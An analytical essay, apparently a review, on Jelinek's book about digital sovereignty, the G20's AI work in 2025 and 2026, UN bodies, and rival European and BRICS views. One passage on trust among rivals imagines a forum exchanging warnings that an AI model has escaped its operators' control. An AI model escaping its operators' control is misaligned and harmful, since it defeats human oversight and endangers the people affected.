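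In the brief's outline, members would elect the people who run the cooperative. A company owned by the cooperative would supply the software, and an independent intermediary would store the data and manage the sharing. Agreements would set out what members and outsiders may do with the data. At Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, ride-hailing drivers used their phones to record their work for companies such as Uber and Lyft. They pooled the records to see how they could earn more, and the cooperative sold data and analysis to city agencies and shared the profits among the drivers.

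A federation platform connects groups like this while leaving each one autonomous. Open standards and common programming interfaces let their systems exchange whatever the members have agreed to share. This ability of systems from different makers or countries to work together is called interoperability. The design could also support federated learning, which trains an AI model by sending only adjustments to the model and leaving the data where they are.

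Here Jelinek comes closest to showing how local control could exist without a closed market. A cooperative gives control to the people who supply the data, whereas a law that reserves data storage for domestic companies gives it to a country by excluding foreign suppliers. The cooperative's members can still buy software from anywhere and exchange data with any partner, domestic or foreign, that accepts their terms.

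There is little evidence that this works on a large scale. Bühler and colleagues present ten case studies, but several are not cooperatives by their own definition. They describe M-Pesa in Kenya, Nubank in Brazil and Halodoc in Indonesia as digital platforms, and Farmerline in Ghana as an agricultural technology company. These cases show that digital services can reach people whom older businesses neglected, but not that cooperatives can work on a large scale. Zenzeleni, a community-owned internet network in South Africa, fits better, though Bühler and colleagues note that regulation and a lack of money hold back its expansion. They also cite estimates that sharing data could contribute up to 4 percent of GDP, but these cover data sharing in general, not the contribution of cooperatives.

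Cooperatives also would not end the dependence that worries governments most. A group of farmers may control its data and still rent computing power from Amazon, and pooled data cannot replace AI chips that a foreign government refuses to sell. The authors ask the G20 to remove legal obstacles, offer grants or cheap loans, train people and agree on compatible rules. Individual countries could do most of this alone, which makes it a more practical starting point than a new committee of world leaders.

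### The G20 in 2025 and 2026

Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, the G20 moved some way towards what Jelinek wanted. Its AI task force met in Cape Town that September, and the chair's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), acknowledged the need for global cooperation while affirming that each jurisdiction may develop and regulate AI for itself. It also encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" alongside long-term partnerships, and noted that common technical standards could support interoperability. This balance is very close to the one at the top of the 2020 agenda.

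The institutional results were modest. The AI for Africa Initiative is a voluntary platform that relies on voluntary contributions, and a new facility at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, advises governments on policy. A chair's statement is also weaker than a declaration that all members have negotiated. The task force covered the same themes as the proposed committee but was not permanent.

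The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and took the opposite approach. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, Geo News reported. Stan points out that this was an argument about procedure, because the United States was asking governments not to create bodies that could write rules, whatever those rules might contain. The G20 cannot force anyone to comply, but officials may cite its agreed wording when they make policy at home.

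The ministers did reach consensus, adopting *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these principles, the news site MeriTalk reports, governments should apply their existing rules for each sector where appropriate. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity". The accompanying ministerial statement acknowledges international cooperation and the G20's earlier AI principles, so the 2019 norms survived. But the proposed committee was further from being created than it had been a year before.

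The 2020 brief anticipated some of this. Jelinek and colleagues expected great-power competition and nationalism to obstruct the committee, and thought large businesses might resist it to protect their privileged, informal access to the G20. In Chapel Hill, the organisers scheduled the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia to appear before the delegates, with Elon Musk and others speaking by video. Geo News notes that the American position largely matched what the biggest AI companies wanted. This doesn't prove that the companies dictated the position, since the administration had its own reasons to favour light regulation, but nobody had to overcome resistance from them.

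### The United Nations and direct talks

China proposed a different kind of cooperation at the same meeting. Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua called for a global AI governance system with broad support and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). That sounds like Jelinek's multilateralism, but it also suits China, which could expect more support among the UN's many developing countries than in a group where wealthy American allies carry more weight.

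The UN already has two of the functions that the 2020 brief assigned to the G20. In 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to assess evidence about AI, which resembles the brief's foresight function. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, which gives countries outside the G20 a voice. Neither body can impose rules. Geo News reported in September 2026 that a UN panel had warned that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and government policy. The warning was useful, but on the same day the United States was urging the G20 to avoid new rules.

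The United States and China also talk directly about AI. Jiang met the head of the American delegation in Chapel Hill. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had removed much of the substance from the G20's agenda and saw the December summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Leaders are due in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the themes.

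Jelinek has reason to be wary of bilateral agreements, because two governments can agree on terms that suit themselves and then present them to everyone else. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly article on AI and sovereignty, describes a world in which "techno-blocs" of states and companies coordinate control over important technology and exclude outsiders. Yet a bilateral arrangement may be the quickest protection against some direct threats. If an AI system run from one country attacks a network in the other, officials need to know whom to call, and two governments can settle that without waiting for eighteen other delegations to agree on the wording. Bilateral arrangements are less suited to structural harms, because poorer countries would bear much of the harm from lost jobs and have no part in the talks.

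### Can a forum that needs consensus repair a lack of trust?

Governments would need to agree to create the committee, but its purpose is to help governments that do not trust one another enough to agree. The ministers' consensus at Chapel Hill does not settle whether they could, because it was on a text that required little of them. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) notes that China agreed only in part to a separate statement by G20 finance ministers, objecting to its language on trade imbalances and debt.

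Jelinek and colleagues did not expect consensus on every question. They wanted a procedure for tolerating ambiguity and conflict, so that members could record their differences, keep debating them and perhaps come to share a view later. The voluntary forum would let these debates begin before anyone had agreed to a permanent institution. They also looked to middle powers, which gain more from common rules than from a contest they cannot win. Canada came to Chapel Hill intending to argue for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety".

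The reply works better for the forum than for the committee. A few willing countries could start the forum without waiting for the United States or China, and middle powers can keep a discussion going. But most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and a committee that neither government supported could not oblige those companies to report an accident. Members can also tolerate disagreement more easily when they are debating principles than when one of them wants to inspect another's systems.

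However, trust may matter less than the authors suppose. Commercial interest has been enough to keep Chinese and Western engineers writing mobile standards together. The equivalent for AI would be something every member of a forum wants even from a rival, such as a quick warning that a model has escaped its operators' control or that criminals have found a new way into banks. If a forum began by exchanging such warnings, its members would have to commit to much less than under a charter covering all of AI, and they could judge from experience whether the others were keeping their word.

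## How the book was received and where others disagree

Searches up to December 2026 found no full-length review of *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. They found only booksellers' pages that repeat the publisher's description, a post by Jelinek for the Hertie School, and reviews of other books.

The same searches found one scholarly work that cites the book, Thielmann and Borbach's *The Digital Leviathan* (2025), in the journal communication +1. They write that the social sciences have shaped the debate on digital sovereignty, and they name Jelinek as an example together with Julia Pohle, Thorsten Thiel and Georg Glasze. Thielmann and Borbach want to study how images and media make sovereign power visible, and they neither accept nor dispute his comparison with the telephone monopolies.

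Other authors leave the book out. Jiang and Belli (2024) survey books on the subject in *Contesting Digital Sovereignty* and remark that there are few, but they do not mention Jelinek's, although they share his interest in poorer countries. Fratini, Hine and colleagues (2024) also do not cite it in their review of the field, *Digital Sovereignty*, which is less surprising because they mainly collected journal articles. This lack of attention is not evidence against his argument, but it means that the disagreements below come from comparing his book with work by authors who were not replying to him.

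### Rival accounts of digital sovereignty

In *Digital sovereignty*, Pohle and Thiel (2020) treat the term more as political speech than as a legal concept, used mostly to say what ought to happen. Some want the state to control networks and data, as when Deutsche Telekom proposed keeping intra-European internet traffic inside Europe. Others want the national economy to rely less on foreign suppliers, which was the purpose of Gaia-X, a Franco-German plan to link smaller European cloud companies through a shared standard. In Germany especially, many also want individuals to understand and control the technology they use, through encryption, data protection and digital education.

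Jelinek's warning applies to claims about states and economies, but has little bearing on encryption or education, which do not close markets. Later authors have stretched the term "digital sovereignty" further. *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025) calls it a political slogan with global appeal, and *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (2026) applies it to organisations, teams and individuals.

Pohle and Thiel also date the revival of sovereignty earlier than Jelinek, who starts from the Huawei sanctions of 2019. They stress 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of surveillance by American intelligence agencies and governments responded by demanding national control over communications and data. Jiang and Belli call the same revelations a critical moment. The earlier date is more convincing, and it weakens Jelinek's explanation, because rivalry with China cannot account for demands that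 Brazilians and Germans were already making in response to American spying.

The two accounts also differ over who is harmed. Jelinek mostly considers harm between countries, such as lost trade and separate research, while Pohle and Thiel worry about what governments do at home, because strengthening digital sovereignty often means building infrastructure for control and possible manipulation. They argue that sovereignty is not an end in itself and that citizens need ways to hold those who exercise it accountable. By Jelinek's definition, a government that kept its market open to every foreign supplier would avoid the trap even if it spied on its own population.

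Fratini and colleagues ask how well different kinds of sovereignty work. They searched Google Scholar country by country for articles from 2014 to 2024, kept 271 of 911 results, and recorded what each state did and why. They derived four models from this material and judged how well each would cope with sudden technological or political change.

| Model | Main examples | Aim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
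| Rights-based | European Union, Switzerland | Protect citizens' rights while keeping the benefits of the market | Detailed rules adapt slowly to new technology |
| Market-oriented | United States | Encourage innovation, with growing use of national security powers | Weak protection of privacy and competition |
| Centralisation | Russia, Iran | Bring control of the internet back to the state | Shuts out business, civil society and foreign partners |
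| State-based | China, North Korea | Self-reliance and growth under state direction | Little public input and slow response to social change |

None of the models combined thorough regulation with quick adaptation. Fratini and colleagues therefore recommend flexible rules, public investment and a relatively free market, and call for cooperation among the great powers that also includes less developed countries. Jelinek could agree with that conclusion. But they mainly ask whether a policy benefits the state that adopts it, while he asks how it affects everyone else. They describe how China kept foreign companies out of a "siloed internal market" until its own were ready to compete abroad, and they credit China with showing that a state can lead innovation. If a silo can benefit the country that builds it, at least for a while, governments may enter Jelinek's trap deliberately.

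The evidence behind the models is uneven. After screening, the collection held 23 articles on China and none on the United States or Britain, so the market-oriented model depends heavily on other literature that Fratini and colleagues added. Their verdicts are also based on their reading, not on measurements of how countries performed in a crisis.

Jiang and Belli define digital sovereignty as agency, power and control in shaping digital infrastructure, data, services and protocols. They emphasise self-determination and accept that companies, communities and individuals can claim it as well as states. They write about the BRICS group, whose early members were Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Indian activists campaigned against Facebook's offer of free but limited web access because they saw it as digital colonialism. South Africa combines Chinese or European equipment with American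 platforms and its own data protection law. In Jelinek's history, poorer countries other than China appear mostly as buyers that rich countries kept out, but in these examples people refuse an offer or combine suppliers to suit themselves.

Brazil is the most awkward case for Jelinek's causal chain, which runs from fear of dependence to restriction. Its government feared dependence too, but responded by backing EllaLink, a new undersea cable to Portugal, so that Brazilian traffic to Europe could avoid American surveillance. Jelinek would presumably welcome the cable, but his chain does not explain why that fear would lead a government to add a connection.

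### Whether fragmentation is always a loss

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller rejects digital sovereignty as a goal, while Jelinek accepts it. In the Internet Governance Project's *Hague keynote sovereignty in cyberspace* (2020), Mueller argues that there is no sovereignty to be had in cyberspace, and that states competing for it will drift towards either national digital islands or one global sovereign that disempowers the rest. Jelinek also fears digital islands but believes a government can pursue sovereignty without creating one.

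Robbins (2026) takes the opposite view in *A Trade-off worth making*. He grants that digital sovereignty will somewhat fragment the internet but denies that this is necessarily bad, because critics simply assume that the present internet benefits its users. Much of it runs on advertising that depends on collecting personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission found that one data broker, a company that trades in such information, had more than 3,000 categories of data on every American consumer. Robbins concludes that, until the world agrees on rules that protect privacy and democracy, states must accept some fragmentation to protect their citizens.

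Robbins also argues that laws of this kind are not protectionist, since a company from any country can choose to obey them. This is a good defence of privacy rules, but it does not cover Jelinek's main examples. Huawei cannot escape a ban on Chinese suppliers by obeying the law, and a Chinese laboratory cannot qualify for an American chip by improving its privacy policy. On privacy, Jelinek and Robbins are closer than they look. Jelinek acknowledges in his Hertie post that market concentration and risks to privacy help explain the demand for sovereignty, and like Robbins he wants global rules. They differ mainly over what a government should do until those rules exist, and the modest results at the G20 in 2026 suggest that agreeing on them will take a long time.

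### Policy answers for Europe

Matthew Kilcoyne, writing in World Commerce Review in 2026, opposes most European sovereignty measures. These include rules that reserve public contracts for domestic firms, requirements to store data locally, and EuroStack, a plan to build European capacity in everything from chips to cloud services and AI. He argues that each measure makes sense by itself, but that together they break up the large market companies need to grow, and that even huge investment would at best let Europe catch up. He would rather have common technical standards, computing facilities shared by EU countries, open data flows with safeguards, and security tests that do not depend on a supplier's nationality. ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarizes his case in *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty*.

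Jelinek would accept nearly all of these remedies, especially the last, since he prefers higher security standards to outright bans. But he would reject Kilcoyne's confidence in dependence on American companies. In the web version of his 2025 article for China Daily, he approves of Europe's determination to narrow what he calls its "80 percent technology dependency gap". Kilcoyne relies on interdependence for protection, which works only if both sides would suffer comparably from a break. Bria (2026), in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, gives a reason to doubt that they would: Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions, and the court could not have done anything similar to Microsoft.

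Bria, who leads the EuroStack initiative, wrote her paper for FEPS, the think tank of Europe's centre-left parties. She presents EuroStack as a way to give Europe real choices, and rejects protectionism and self-sufficiency. Europe would share what it builds through partnerships with India, Brazil and the African Union, and would propose a facility that gives developing countries subsidised access to powerful computers. She also wants a coalition for shared digital infrastructure, with at least ten founding members from outside the EU.

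Bria's plan is close to Jelinek's programme but more concrete. He would welcome its attention to poorer countries and the role it gives the United Nations. He would be warier of a coalition meant to offer an alternative to both American and Chinese technology, because he holds that the West and China must settle their differences through common institutions, though Bria does allow for cooperation with both powers where interests align. The harder problem is whether Europe can build what she describes. She estimates the cost in hundreds of billions of euros over a decade, and Fratini and colleagues note that Gaia-X, an earlier attempt at independence, ended up involving American and Chinese companies or their European subsidiaries.

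In *Autonomy through partnerships*, Bômont and von der Brelie (2026) of the EU's security research institute also reject the idea that Europe can become autonomous alone. They mapped 199 digital initiatives that the EU leads, funds or coordinates abroad, from undersea cables to cybercrime training. They recommend fewer, better partnerships, chosen for trust, technological value and geopolitical alignment. Japan and South Korea rank high because they can help secure semiconductors and other technologies that Europe lacks.

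Jelinek would accept the cables, the training and the search for more than one supplier. He would object to choosing partners by alignment, since his Hertie post lists "like-mindedness" among the slogans of a divided world and warns against small alliances. The inventory supports part of each position. It shows that pursuing sovereignty has not stopped Europe from working widely with others. But the EU has no formal framework for digital cooperation with China, and a dialogue due in 2026 was postponed. A count of initiatives also doesn't show how much money each involves or whether it achieved anything. Bômont and von der Brelie themselves find the effort fragmented and slow to deliver.

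### Jelinek's position in 2025

In April 2025 China Daily published Jelinek's article on its website and, two days later, a version in its global print edition. In both, Jelinek calls digital sovereignty "today's defining policy strategy". He defines it as making independent choices and building technological capability "without resorting to protectionism and coercion". He says countries of the Global South could benefit from a "Digital Westphalia", a reference to the peace of 1648, which people associate with a system of legally equal states.

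The definition refines the book's thesis. Jelinek had already described both the legitimate aim and the slide into protectionism in the Hertie post, but by 2025 the emphasis had shifted from protectionism toward the aim.

The larger change is in who Jelinek thinks might repair the system. In the earlier post he put his hopes in reformed multilateral institutions, while in the article he looks to Chinese initiatives on AI governance and to Chinese companies that release their models openly. If these efforts continue, he writes, China will not become the next AI hegemon but will foster "a more inclusive form of dominance". Open models help other countries, which can run and adapt them without permission, but they do not provide chips or data centres, and a company can keep its next model closed. It is also hard to see how one country's dominance, however inclusive, fits a system of equal states.

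One difficulty with the historical comparison is that, as Jiang and Belli point out, centuries of colonisation followed the Westphalian treaties, so legal equality among European states did little for the rest of the world. Jelinek recognises that a digital version would need to give poorer countries actual capacity.

One passage in the web version is in tension with the book's argument. Jelinek quotes China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough", and then suggests that Europe has found similar determination after its split with the United States. If blockades produce breakthroughs, silos might encourage innovation instead of ending it. Jelinek could answer that a restriction spurs its target while slowing innovation worldwide, which is plausible, but he does not make that argument in the article.

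### The United States and China

*Attributes of Digital Sovereignty* (2025) lists hypocrisy as one of five features that characterise claims to sovereignty, and Jelinek's articles also apply a double standard. In China Daily, he calls American export controls on AI technology "primarily" a "raw attempt to contain China" without considering the military reasons their supporters give, and he does not mention China's exclusion of foreign companies. In the Hertie post, he describes American pressure on Japan to open its telecommunications market as coercion, but treats China's demand that foreign companies hand over technology as part of a sound development strategy.

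Jelinek could argue that export controls deserve harsher criticism than blocks on foreign websites, because a government that refuses to sell chips deprives other countries of technology, while one that blocks websites mostly limits its own citizens. He could also argue that poor countries need protection that rich ones do not, but that defence no longer covers China, which he describes as ahead in 5G and close behind the United States in the most advanced AI.

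He was more balanced in the Hertie post, where he cites the Chinese slogan "self-reliance" alongside Western ones as a sign of the shift towards protectionism. Bria is more balanced still. She criticises an American-led alliance over chips and minerals, but also says China's Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital investment abroad, makes other countries depend on Beijing. Bômont and von der Brelie describe such dependence in Central Asia, where Chinese companies supply much of the equipment and the software that runs on it. Their account directly challenges the idea of inclusive dominance.

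China Daily is a state-owned newspaper, and its byline for Jelinek lists his post at Beijing's Taihe Institute. The web version says the views are not necessarily the paper's. These ties are a reason to check what he leaves out, just as Bria's position is a reason to check her claims for EuroStack, but such ties do not make either author wrong. His case against American controls should be judged by their effects, which are mixed. His favourable view of China is weaker because he leaves out China's internet, which fits the book's definition of a technology silo better than any market in Europe or the United States. Including it would strengthen his claim that the silos are returning.
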